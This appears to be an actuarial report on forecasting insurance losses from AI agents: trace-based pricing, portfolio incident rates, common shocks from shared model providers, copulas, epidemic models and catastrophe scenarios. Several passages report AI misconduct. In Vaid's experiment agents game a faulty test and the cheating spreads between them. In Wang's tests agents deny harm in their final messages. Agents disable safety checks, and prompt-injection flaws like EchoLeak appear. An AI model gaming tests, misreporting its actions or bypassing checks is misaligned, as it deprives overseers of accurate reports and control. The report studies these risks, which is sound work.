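Xu and colleagues tested pricing from traces on 25,000 simulated tasks for four kinds of customer. It missed the expected loss by $569 per task on average, while a flat premium for everyone missed by $17,700. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task to subsidise financial firms. It is believable that pricing from traces did better, since a flat price is bound to fit very different customers badly. The size of the improvement is less meaningful, because the simulation generated the traces from the same hidden failure probabilities that determined the expected losses, and real logs would be much less informative.

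An expert also reviewed the labels that the method gave to 300 real traces and accepted 295 unchanged. The expert saw the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely. Reviewers marked the reasoning behind the loss estimate as fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The audit shows the labels are reasonable, but it can't show the dollar amounts are right.

Xu and colleagues used 1,000 real traces from coding agents to calculate the effect of reviewing a task whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of review. Reviewing 18.8% of tasks under this rule cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,069. A simpler rule that reviewed every use of a dangerous tool cut that average only to $5,018 and required reviewing 25.7% of tasks. Accurate premiums alone didn't reduce the worst losses, since a premium only changes who pays.

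Xu and colleagues used real traces but assumed the dollar values of the losses, because no claims history for AI agents exists. They were guided by 31 public losses from related fields. They also assumed how much loss a review prevents. If real reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the reduction would be far smaller than 72%.

The score is also a weak predictor of failure. On 5,000 coding traces, it ranked a randomly chosen failed task as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.637). Guessing would achieve 50%, and a machine-learning model that is harder to explain to customers achieved 67.6%. "Failure" here means that the agent didn't complete its coding task, which usually costs an insurer nothing. In a small test on customer-service tasks, higher scores could even go with fewer failures, because agents sometimes failed by doing too little.

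An insurer can still use the method to decide which actions to review, because that requires only a rough ranking. It shouldn't use the resulting premiums until it has claims data to calibrate them.

### Is capability outrunning reliability?

Trout and colleagues argue that incidents per use are falling while the worst incidents are getting worse, because agents' capability is growing faster than their reliability. The two trends are compatible. If h halves while A triples and V doubles, each action is less likely to cause an incident, but the firm has 1.5 times as many incidents and three times the losses.

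In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

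However, that overall score excludes safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters. The newest models broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. This result matters more to an insurer than whether an agent completes a task the same way each time. But it comes from only 26 customer-service tasks. Even a model with no severe violations in 130 runs could have a true rate of up to 2.3% by the rule of three, so the test provides little evidence about catastrophes.

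The evidence that the worst losses are growing is weaker. Trout and colleagues compare an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with later lawsuits over deaths and over a solar company's lost contracts. None of these cases is a cyber incident, and some are unproven allegations. The largest loss on record also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if each new incident is no more dangerous than the last. With a ξ of 0.5, four times as many incidents would roughly double the largest loss.

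Firms are giving agents more valuable work, which is a better reason to expect larger losses. Based on a comparison with freelance job postings, Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25% in seven months. A task's value isn't the same as the damage an agent could do, but firms probably give agents wider access for more important work. It therefore seems reasonable to let h fall in the forecast while A and V rise, and to test a heavier tail separately.

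### The portfolio's added incidents

The insurer can now add its clients' own agents to the forecast. It includes only deployments that clients have added since 2025, to avoid counting that year's incidents twice. The deployments and rates in the table are assumptions, as is the average loss of $116,000, which is the same as for ordinary claims.

| Case | Added deployments | Incidents per deployment a year | Added incidents | Added loss |
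|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | $0.6 million |
| Central | 8,000 | 0.25% | 20 | $2.3 million |
| High | 12,000 | 0.5% | 60 | $7.0 million |

The adjustment for attackers brought the forecast to 175 claims and $19.3 million. It lowered the average claim to about $110,000, because the claims it added were cheaper than the rest. The central case adds 20 incidents, which bring the forecast to 195 claims and $21.6 million and raise expected losses by 12%. The low case raises them by 3% and the high case by 36%. Without approval, the haulage company's agent has an incident rate of 2.5% a year. This is ten times the central rate, because the agent deletes data every day, while many of the portfolio's agents can't delete anything.

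Existing data can't show which case is right, but the insurer could narrow the range by following 600 typical deployments for a year. If it found no incidents, it could rule out annual rates above 0.5% with 95% confidence. It would need to check the affected systems itself instead of relying on the agents' reports. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

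## Modelling losses that strike many organisations at once

The forecast so far, 195 claims and $21.6 million a year, treats claims as independent. It leaves out common shocks, in which one event causes losses at many organisations at once. A common shock can be so rare that it hardly changes the expected loss, yet large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

Firms that run agents can suffer losses together because a provider they all depend on fails, because attackers exploit a weakness shared by many deployments of one model, or because harmful behaviour spreads from agent to agent. Insurers need to model these three causes separately because different factors determine how many firms each can affect and how quickly.

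### When a shared provider fails

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A failure at one provider would affect only the deployments that use its models. That would be about 27% of the market if the three had equal shares, but a failure at the largest would affect 60% if the shares were 60%, 10% and 10%. The insurer's exposure depends on the largest share that any one provider has among the insurer's own clients, which may be very different from the largest share in the market as a whole.

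Firms can also share a dependency without using the same model. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on, so an outage at one data centre may stop two different models. Software built on top of the models is another shared dependency. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce product that could have leaked customer data and affected every agent built with it.

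A provider can fail by going offline or by supplying something harmful. An outage that only leaves agents idle doesn't count as agent-caused, but the insurer may still have to pay for it, so the forecast should include it on a separate line. A faulty update that leads agents to delete their owners' data does count. Nothing that serious has happened yet, but in 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update a week later. The episode showed that one company's decision can change a widely used model's behaviour for all its users at once.

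### A weakness that many deployments share

The losses from a shared weakness depend on how widely attackers exploit it before it is fixed. For example, Leung and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions work without a click from the victim. Every customer with the same configuration could have been a target, but an attacker would still have had to reach each one.

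Faster attackers would reach more victims before a fix arrives. In *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the Casualty Actuarial Society's account of a 2025 talk, the cyber analyst Matthew Berninger imagines an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100, and says that this "could start to look like an aggregation". If every attack succeeds and a fix takes three weeks, the same weakness leads to 300 victims instead of 30.

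Berninger also compares a model that runs on its provider's computers to a shop, and a model that a firm downloads to goods brought home. Customers lose access to a hosted model if the provider's service stops, whereas a bug in a downloaded model is already inside the firm's own systems. A weakness can last longer in downloaded models because each firm has to replace its own copy, while a provider can repair a hosted model for all customers at once.

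So far, researchers have found most of the documented weaknesses before criminals used them widely. The only attacks Trout and colleagues know of that could affect nearly all agents are demonstrations. They also point out that developers often rebuild much of the technology, so old flaws have less time to cause harm. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it will continue only if researchers keep finding the flaws first.

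### Spread from agent to agent

The best evidence of contagion between agents comes from an experiment on cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

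Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the others, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

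Those percentages alone can't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours to agents at random. Other experiments in the study are stronger evidence. When Vaid added one cheat, marked as accepted, to the record of teammates' work, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in the model used for the networks and from 9% to 86% in an older one. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

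Methods that weaken security could also spread between agents. If an agent switches off a safety check to finish a job and saves the method in a file that the company's other agents read, they may copy it, as Vaid's agents copied the cheat. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also shared information on a message board, so agents can spread harmful methods outside an experiment designed to study this.

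But a cheat on a coding test is a poor substitute for a security failure. The cheating harmed nobody, and agents that followed the rules were certain to fail the test, which is rarely true of ordinary work. The networks used a single model, and models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating also didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

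For an insurer, the main limitation of Vaid's experiments is that the agents read one another's work by design, which agents at different firms seldom do. The experiments are therefore better evidence for a larger loss at one firm than for losses at many. Contagion between firms would need a channel such as a public code library, or a malicious instruction that copies itself from one agent's messages to the next. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have built such self-spreading instructions, but that none has caused a major loss. The 44% figure is a good reason to model contagion, but the insurer shouldn't use the figure as an infection rate.

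### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Two events that didn't involve AI show how large common shocks can get, and what stops them from getting larger.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive malware, later named NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used. It spread to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which compiles loss estimates for insurers, put the insured part at about $3 billion, much of it under property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The insurance market Lloyd's responded by requiring property reinsurance to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly, according to Leung and colleagues.

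The way NotPetya spread limited its damage. The malware got in mainly through Ukrainian software, then moved within company networks and across the links between them. It did not search the whole internet for targets, so most firms with no connection to Ukraine escaped.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which monitors outages for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. The total for all victims was higher, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for NotPetya.

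The CrowdStrike outage affected a huge number of machines but was reversible. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, which spared computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. The update destroyed no data, and technicians could repair a machine by deleting one file, though they often had to do so by hand.

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher whose work CAS cites, argues that this reversibility makes the maximum loss from cyber incidents lower than that from other disasters. A common shock from agents may or may not be reversible. If a faulty update makes agents stop working, firms can wait for the provider to withdraw it, as they did with CrowdStrike. If it makes them delete data or send payments, withdrawing it won't undo those actions, and the losses may resemble NotPetya's more closely.

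### Seven outages in one week

In November 2026, seven large organisations had technology failures within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the causes that the organisations gave:

| Organisation | Date in November | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 (other reports say 12) | A hidden defect in a network fix |
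| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 | A malfunction in its own network |
| United Airlines | 16 | A system outage, cause not given |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | A software bug |
| Apple | 17 | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 | A technical issue |
| National Security Agency | 17 | Scheduled maintenance |

The US government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the failures or that they were linked. An analyst who treated them as one common shock would overestimate how often such shocks happen and how many organisations each one reaches.

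Clusters like this can happen by chance. Suppose 100 outages of this size happen each year, independently of one another. An average week has about two, and the Poisson probability of seven or more in a particular week is below 0.4%. Over 52 weeks, however, the chance that at least one week has seven or more is about 17%. People also notice smaller failures once a few big ones have made the news. Marriott's sign-in trouble might have attracted little attention in another month.

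A weaker link is still possible, because organisations were hurrying to fix serious flaws that AI tools had recently found in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed this patching for the National Security Agency's outage. If a rush to patch makes failures more likely everywhere for a few months, the insurer should model it as a higher incident rate for that year, which the negative binomial model already allows for. It should use a common shock only if one faulty patch breaks many clients' systems.

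The Microsoft failure by itself was a common shock to Microsoft's customers. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, reports that it lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Many cyber policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted 8 or 12 hours, so insurers' losses depend heavily on an outage's length. Suppose an insurer has 2,500 clients who each lose $5,000 an hour, and their policies pay for losses after the twelfth hour. The insurer would pay nothing for a 10-hour outage, but $60,000 per client, or $150 million in total, for a 24-hour one. In practice it would pay less, because Hinton notes that many claims depend on whether the client can prove it lost income.

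*Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports estimates of the insured loss from the Microsoft outage between $100 million and $700 million. CyberCube thought the loss would most likely be below $100 million and at most $350 million, according to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*. The range for a future event should be at least as wide, since specialists differed this much about one that had already happened.

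### Why more clients don't reduce the risk

An insurer's average loss per firm usually becomes more predictable as it insures more firms. If N firms have independent losses, each with variance σ², the variance of the average loss per firm is σ² ÷ N, which shrinks towards zero as N rises.

A common shock changes this. Suppose a shock happens in a given year with probability q. Without it, each firm's loss has mean m₀ and variance σ₀². With it, they are m₁ and σ₁². Once it is known whether the shock has happened, the firms' losses are independent. The variance of the average loss is then

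Var(average) = [(1 − q)σ₀² + qσ₁²] ÷ N + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².

The left-hand part comes from differences in luck between firms and disappears as N grows. The right-hand part comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be, and adding clients can't reduce it because it doesn't contain N. Xu and colleagues derive the same limit for agents that share a faulty model update, and conclude that even an insurer that prices each client accurately needs coverage limits, reinsurance, exclusions or government support for such events.

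### A shock to the portfolio

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update leads agents at 2,500 of the 10,000 insured firms to corrupt their owners' data, at a cost of $100,000 per firm. This shock would cost $250 million, but at a 1% chance it adds only $2.5 million to the expected yearly loss, raising it about 12% from the earlier $21.6 million. Under the counting rule, the shock is one event with 2,500 incidents.

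Each firm has a 0.25% chance of this loss in any year (1% × 25%). The chance would be the same if firms suffered such losses independently, at an average of 25 firms a year. No single firm's record could show the difference, but the insurer's risk is completely different:

| Number of firms | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent | With a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $499 | $2,525 |
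| 1,000 | $158 | $2,491 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $2,488 |
| 100,000 | $16 | $2,487 |

The expected loss is $250 per firm in every cell. In the right-hand column, the standard deviation approaches the limit in the formula, √(0.01 × 0.99) × $25,000, where $25,000 is the shock's cost averaged over all the firms. For the portfolio's 10,000 firms, the total loss has a standard deviation of about $25 million, compared with $0.5 million if losses were independent.

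The insurer has to charge for this risk as well as for the expected loss. To survive the shock, it needs access to about $250 million. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $20 million a year, eight times the expected loss from the shock. Reinsurance can spread the cost, but other insurers' clients use the same models, so a reinsurer may face claims from all those insurers at once.

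The 1% yearly probability of a shock is the weakest input. Ten years without a shock would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%, and agents have been in wide use for much less than ten years. Ordinary cyber events offer a rough check. In the insurance claims that Henderson and colleagues studied, a shared event with ten times as many victims was five to seven times less likely. If the portfolio has two events a year that each strike at least two clients, extending that pattern gives a yearly probability of 0.5% to 1.4% for an event that strikes 2,500 clients. The 1% is therefore plausible, but this estimate extends the pattern a long way and assumes that agents' failures follow it.

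Small changes in the shock's probability also have a large effect on the 1-in-100-year loss. A shock with a yearly probability of 2% determines that figure, while one with a probability of 0.5% may hardly affect it, even though it could still bankrupt the insurer. The insurer should therefore also look at rarer losses when it combines the parts of the forecast.

The cost per firm also needs a range. If individual losses vary around $100,000, the differences largely cancel out across 2,500 firms, but an error in the average carries through to the total. Suppose the average loss is $20,000 if the provider withdraws the update within an hour and $300,000 if it takes a day. The total loss is then $50 million or $750 million.

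### Copulas and epidemic models

The common-shock model has only two kinds of year. When links between firms are more gradual, forecasters often use a copula, a function that joins separate loss distributions into one. If F₁ and F₂ give the probabilities that two firms' losses stay below x₁ and x₂, the probability that both do is

P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)).

The copula C describes all the dependence between the losses, so the insurer can keep the loss curves it has already fitted and try different copulas with them.

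The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. In a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, a firm has about a 13% chance of a 1-in-100-year loss in a year when another firm has one. That chance falls towards zero for increasingly rare losses. In a t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 25%. To choose between them, an insurer would need many years of losses for the same firms, including several years that were bad for most of them, and no such record exists for agents.

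Epidemic models suit harm that spreads, because they follow it from one firm to the next. In the simplest version, each infected firm infects c others a day while almost everyone is still vulnerable, and stays infectious for d days until someone isolates it. The average number of firms that each early victim infects is

R = c × d.

If R is below 1, each outbreak dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) victims. If R is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches a share z of the connected firms, where

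z = 1 − e^(−R × z).

Suppose each infected firm infects 0.3 others a day until it is isolated. If isolation takes three days, R is 0.9 and the average outbreak has 10 victims. If it takes five days, R is 1.5 and a large outbreak reaches about 58% of connected firms, or roughly 2,300 out of 4,000. An insurer that had seen only outbreaks of about 10 firms would have no warning that a two-day delay in isolation could lead to one this large.

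An epidemic model needs data on which firms' agents exchange information, how often contact passes on the harm, and how long isolation takes. An insurer would need to measure the links between its own clients. Multiplying Vaid's 44% by six neighbours would give an R of about 2.6, but that figure would be unreliable because some agents had several cheating neighbours. It would also describe a network in which every agent reads six others' work in every round.

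### Does AI create a new single point of failure?

CyberCube defines a single point of failure as a cyber incident on shared technology that could disrupt many companies. In their 2025 talk, staff of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI alone had not created one. Rich McCauley, who advises on catastrophe models there, said that too few firms depended on AI and that they would lose too little revenue if it failed. He and his colleagues expected AI mainly to make existing attacks more frequent and severe. CAS reports that CyberCube and another modelling company, Cyence, agreed at the time.

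CyberCube has since put more emphasis on accumulation. Insurance Times (2026) quotes a CyberCube director as saying that dependence on a few dominant providers creates "shared points of exposure across insureds". In Insurance Post's *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*, CyberCube's vice president of engineering, Richard Ford, says that underwriters now have to price a risk that keeps changing. Leung and colleagues call dependence on a few model providers the clearest new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb one client's very large AI loss but couldn't easily price a provider's mistake that affects many clients at once.

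The two sides are closer than they seem. Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, produced with CyberCube in 2024, already warned that a compromised model could become a single point of failure for every customer using it. CyberCube's warning is also partly conditional, since in *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* it expects explicit models of shared AI providers to become more necessary if AI turns from a helpful addition into core infrastructure.

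The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many firms a failure would reach and how much each would lose. Guy Carpenter describes CyberCube's catastrophe model as having separate parts for frequency, footprint (which companies an event reaches) and severity, so it can represent either view. If a shock reached 250 firms and each lost $20,000, it would cost the portfolio $5 million, which the insurer could treat as an ordinary bad month. If it reached 2,500 firms and each lost $100,000, it would cost $250 million.

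McCauley's argument may well have been right in 2025, but it depends on how much firms rely on AI, and Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300% that year. CyberCube sells accumulation models, so it benefits if insurers worry about accumulation. Even so, modelling the shared providers explicitly is the safer choice, because if few clients depend on them, the modelled footprint will be small and including them will do no harm.

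The insurer can estimate the footprint by asking each client which models, cloud companies and agent software it uses, and how long it could operate without them. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks these dependencies across the market, so an insurer will learn more about its own exposure by asking than from any public source.

### What could limit a common shock

The largest losses are smaller when firms use different models. Suppose the 2,500 firms in the example are split equally among five models instead of sharing one, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a faulty update each year. The expected loss is still $2.5 million a year, but each shock costs $50 million instead of $250 million. The chance of at least one shock in a year rises to about 5%, but the standard deviation of the yearly loss falls from $25 million to $11 million.

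This benefit depends on the models failing independently. Trout and colleagues point out that one provider's models often fail in different ways, which helps even firms that use a single provider. But different companies' models could share a weakness if they were trained on the same corrupted data or use the same protocol to connect to tools. In the example, a flaw common to all five models would cause the $250 million loss again.

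Fallback providers help mainly with outages. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers of AI applications have a backup ready from another provider. A firm that can switch within minutes may lose almost nothing when its main provider stops working. But if thousands of firms switch at once, they could overload the second provider. Trout and colleagues therefore want common rules for spreading the extra demand. They also want "circuit breakers" that slow or isolate large groups of agents that behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

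Warnings can slow contagion if they arrive early. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they didn't. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A firm trying to stop a dangerous shortcut should therefore remove it from shared files quickly rather than rely on a later correction.

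Insurers mostly limit their exposure to common shocks through their contracts. Trout and colleagues report that insurers exclude large outages at model providers and cap AI cover at tens of millions of dollars. These measures protect the insurer but leave its clients with the loss. Exclusions may also fail, because without detailed logs the insurer can't prove that a provider's fault caused a client's loss. If a court rejected the exclusion in the example portfolio, the insurer could owe $250 million for a risk it had never charged for.

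## Building catastrophe scenarios and combining the parts

The example assumes a common shock that hits 2,500 firms, costs each of them $100,000 and has a 1% chance of happening in a year. The insurer can't estimate these numbers from past claims, because no agent-caused event on that scale has happened. It can instead write a scenario, a specific account of an event that could happen, and estimate what would trigger it, how many organisations it would reach, how long it would last, how much each organisation would lose and how likely it is in a year.

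Trout and colleagues say the insurance industry still has to build formal catastrophe scenarios for AI. They want each scenario to define the event, trace how losses spread and estimate the largest probable loss, so that an insurer can decide how much capital and reinsurance it needs. They are encouraged by nuclear insurers, who could accurately assess the risk of rare accidents by the 1970s with very little data. But those insurers did their own plant inspections, and reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

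### A precedent from malware

The insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re built a catastrophe model for malware and published all its inputs. *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) applies the model to a synthetic portfolio of 20,000 policies and scales the results up to a world market with $14 billion in yearly premiums.

| Scenario | Trigger | Insured loss | Share of yearly premium |
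|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | Insiders hide data-wiping code in an update to widely used software | $28 billion | 200% |
| Self-spreading malware | Criminals combine leaked state hacking tools with AI-written phishing | $35 billion | 247% |
| Attack on industry | Attackers exploit a system common in several industrial sectors | $13 billion | 92% |

The modellers started from real attacks and asked how each could have been worse, a method called counterfactual analysis. Making one feature of an attack worse sometimes reduced the insured loss. An attack on the power grid, for example, would do more economic damage, but cyber policies usually exclude the failure of public utilities.

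The model calculates the footprint, the share of firms that an attack disrupts, in four steps: getting in, gaining higher permissions, moving to other machines and doing damage. At each step it multiplies the share of firms exposed by the share of those attacks that succeed. For the best-defended firms in the self-spreading scenario, this gives

(0.75 × 0.10) × (0.75 × 0.60) × (0.70 × 0.70) × (1.00 × 0.70) ≈ 1.2%.

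The result is 17% for the worst-defended firms. The supply-chain scenario reverses the pattern because well-run firms install updates quickly, so more of them receive the malicious update before anyone notices. That update disrupts 5.7% of the best-defended firms and 4.6% of the worst-defended, although the best-defended recover in an average of 5 days and the worst-defended in 21. The same could happen with agents, because the firms that adopt new models fastest would be the first to receive a faulty one.

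For each disrupted firm, the model calculates

interruption loss = daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage.

A manufacturer with $50 million in annual revenue that loses 83% of it for 10 days, at a gross margin of 29%, has an interruption loss of about $330,000. The model adds $300,000 for investigation and recovery. Firms that stop an attack partway still pay some of these extra costs, and such partial losses make up 45% of the total in the self-spreading scenario. The model also adds losses at firms that depend on a disrupted supplier. A forecast that counted only the firms that had to stop work would therefore miss much of the cost.

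The modellers disagreed most about how long outages would last. The median outage in Beazley's claims was 2.5 days, but those claims came from ordinary attacks, and the modellers judged the figure too low for an event that overwhelms repair firms everywhere. Increasing the footprint by half raises the insured loss by half, which is more than lengthening outages by half does.

AI agents weaken two of the model's assumptions. In the industrial scenario, only 10% of attacks on the best-defended firms reach more critical systems, partly because no human operator guides the malware. An agent could do some of that operator's work. If it raised the success rate to 50%, the footprint among those firms would be five times as large. The model also leaves out ransoms as a separate cost because a gang couldn't handle many thousands of payments at once, but agents might be able to.

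Georgiou gives no probability for any scenario. The modellers considered attaching a distribution to every input but decided that this would create "an illusion of sophistication". That is reasonable for a stress test, which only checks whether insurers would survive. But an insurer needs at least a rough probability to price a risk.

### A scenario for a faulty model update

The same structure can show what the example's $250 million shock would require. All the inputs below are assumptions.

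| Input | Value | How the insurer might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A faulty model update | Agents start to corrupt the data they are meant to maintain |
| Firms reached | 2,500 | Half of the 10,000 firms let agents change live data, and half of those use the affected provider |
| Duration | 8 days | Time to find the damage and restore the data |
| Loss per firm | $100,000 | Lost profit of $59,000 plus about $40,000 for recovery |
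| Yearly probability | 1% | 20% × 10% × 50% |

The lost profit comes from applying the malware model's formula to a firm with $10 million in revenue that loses 90% of it at a margin of 30%. The recovery cost is close to Beazley's average of $44,000 for data recovery claims above $10,000 at firms with revenue between $5 million and $10 million.

The probability is the product of three estimates: a 20% yearly chance that a major provider releases a seriously faulty update, a 10% chance that the fault makes agents destroy data instead of just working badly, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it before most of the damage is done. The second and third estimates each assume that the previous step has happened. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering model in 2025 provides some evidence for the first estimate, but the other two are based on judgement.

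For simplicity, the scenario's $250 million loss excludes partial and indirect losses. If another 2,500 firms use the same provider and spend $10,000 each checking their systems, the loss rises by $25 million. If 500 more firms depend on the damaged ones and lose half as much profit as those firms do, the loss rises by another $15 million.

A footprint of 25% is wider than any in the malware model, whose inputs were already set close to what was thought to be the technical limit. A footprint this wide is still conceivable, because a hosted model can reach all its users without breaking into anything. But 2,500 firms is a severe assumption, so the insurer should also write milder versions.

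### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Because one scenario can't cover every way that agents might cause a catastrophe, Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for producing many. One group writes a detailed scenario of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly rate and average loss. A coordinator adds the result to a running total, publishes it and asks for the next scenario.

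The proposal builds on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurers. In one year's scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Although no such attack has happened, these details let each insurer look up which of its clients are in the affected area and estimate what it would owe.

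The method uses the compound model with a Poisson number of events. For each scenario, the underwriters supply a rate λ and a mean loss m, and the expected yearly loss from all the scenarios is

λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂ + λ₃m₃ + …

The sum is valid only if the scenarios don't overlap and every mean loss is finite. It gives only an expected loss, so to draw an exceedance curve, the insurer also needs the range of possible losses in each scenario.

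Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst who doesn't write scenarios will underestimate risk. If the analyst has probability π of thinking of a scenario anyway, the average underestimate is (1 − π)λm, where λm is the scenario's expected annual loss. The faulty update has an expected loss of $2.5 million a year, so an analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would underestimate the risk by $2 million a year on average. This assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. The argument is mathematical and the paper includes no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the routine improves real forecasts. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that scenario writers may keep returning to familiar ideas, that real attacks can come in clusters, and that attackers could learn from the scenarios.

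The routine is useful even if the probabilities are inaccurate, because a good story includes a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In the faulty update, the provider could have released the new version to 1% of customers first, which would have limited the damage to 25 firms and $2.5 million.

### Why a vivid story seems too likely

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but can only lower its probability. If a faulty update has a 1% chance of corrupting data at thousands of firms this year, the chance that it does so on a Friday is about 0.14%. People often judge the more detailed version more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

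Keeping the scenario writers and underwriters apart is meant to counter inflated rate estimates, because people can more easily doubt a story they didn't invent. Carpenter and colleagues show that this helps only if the underwriters lower their estimated rate enough as the imagined disaster gets bigger. If they are as alarmed as the writers, the inflated estimate enters the forecast uncorrected.

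The insurer can use the detailed story to estimate the loss and a broader description to estimate the probability. The underwriters would work out what clients lose if agents corrupt data for eight days, then estimate the chance of any faulty update with roughly that effect. Using the probability of the exact story would make the forecast too low, because that probability is close to zero and excludes similar disasters that nobody wrote down.

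Breaking an event into many steps can also make it look too unlikely. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give a combined chance of 0.8%, but some of the later steps may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. Georgiou notes that splitting the malware model's four steps into more could change the footprint, and that it is unclear whether the new figure would be more accurate.

### Counting each catastrophe once

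Scenarios often overlap. In an example from Wilkins, two data-breach scenarios begin with the same point of failure but spread differently. A data breach can also follow when a victim refuses to pay a ransom, so a model with separate categories for breaches and ransomware may count the same incident twice.

Suppose one scenario is a faulty update that corrupts data, with a yearly probability of 1%. Another is that agents at many firms delete their backups, with a probability of 0.8%. If a faulty update causes the deletions in 0.5 of those 0.8 percentage points, adding the two probabilities gives 1.8%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

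1% + 0.8% − 0.5% = 1.3%.

At $250 million per catastrophe, the double counting would raise the expected yearly loss from $3.25 million to $4.5 million.

To avoid this, the insurer can sort scenarios by their first cause, with separate branches for a failure at a provider, an attack on a shared weakness, and harm that spreads between agents. Each scenario would go in only one branch. A court ruling that made companies liable for more of their agents' mistakes would raise the cost of incidents already in the forecast, so the insurer should treat it as a change in severity instead of giving it a branch, though Trout and colleagues list such rulings as a source of joint losses.

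The scenarios can also overlap with ordinary claims. The 154 baseline claims come from a year that included some events with several victims, so the common shock should cover only events too large to have appeared in that record.

### Adding the streams

The forecast now has four streams. Adding their expected losses gives the mean total loss, even when the streams are linked. The table gives each stream's expected yearly loss in millions of dollars.

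| Stream | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 154 ordinary claims | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Attackers' use of better agents | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Agents that firms run themselves | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Common shock | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Total | 19.1 | 24.1 | 42.2 |

For attackers, the low case includes only the rise in email compromise, and the central case adds the related transfer fraud. The high case also assumes that all ransomware gangs use the best AI. For the common shock, the low case is a 0.5% chance of losing $50 million, and the high case is a 1.4% chance of losing $750 million.

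The low and high totals each come from moving every uncertain input in the same direction, so the range between them has no known probability. The high case isn't absurd, though, because one change could raise several inputs at once. If agents became much more capable within a year, attackers would benefit, firms would give their own agents more work, and more of them would depend on the same models.

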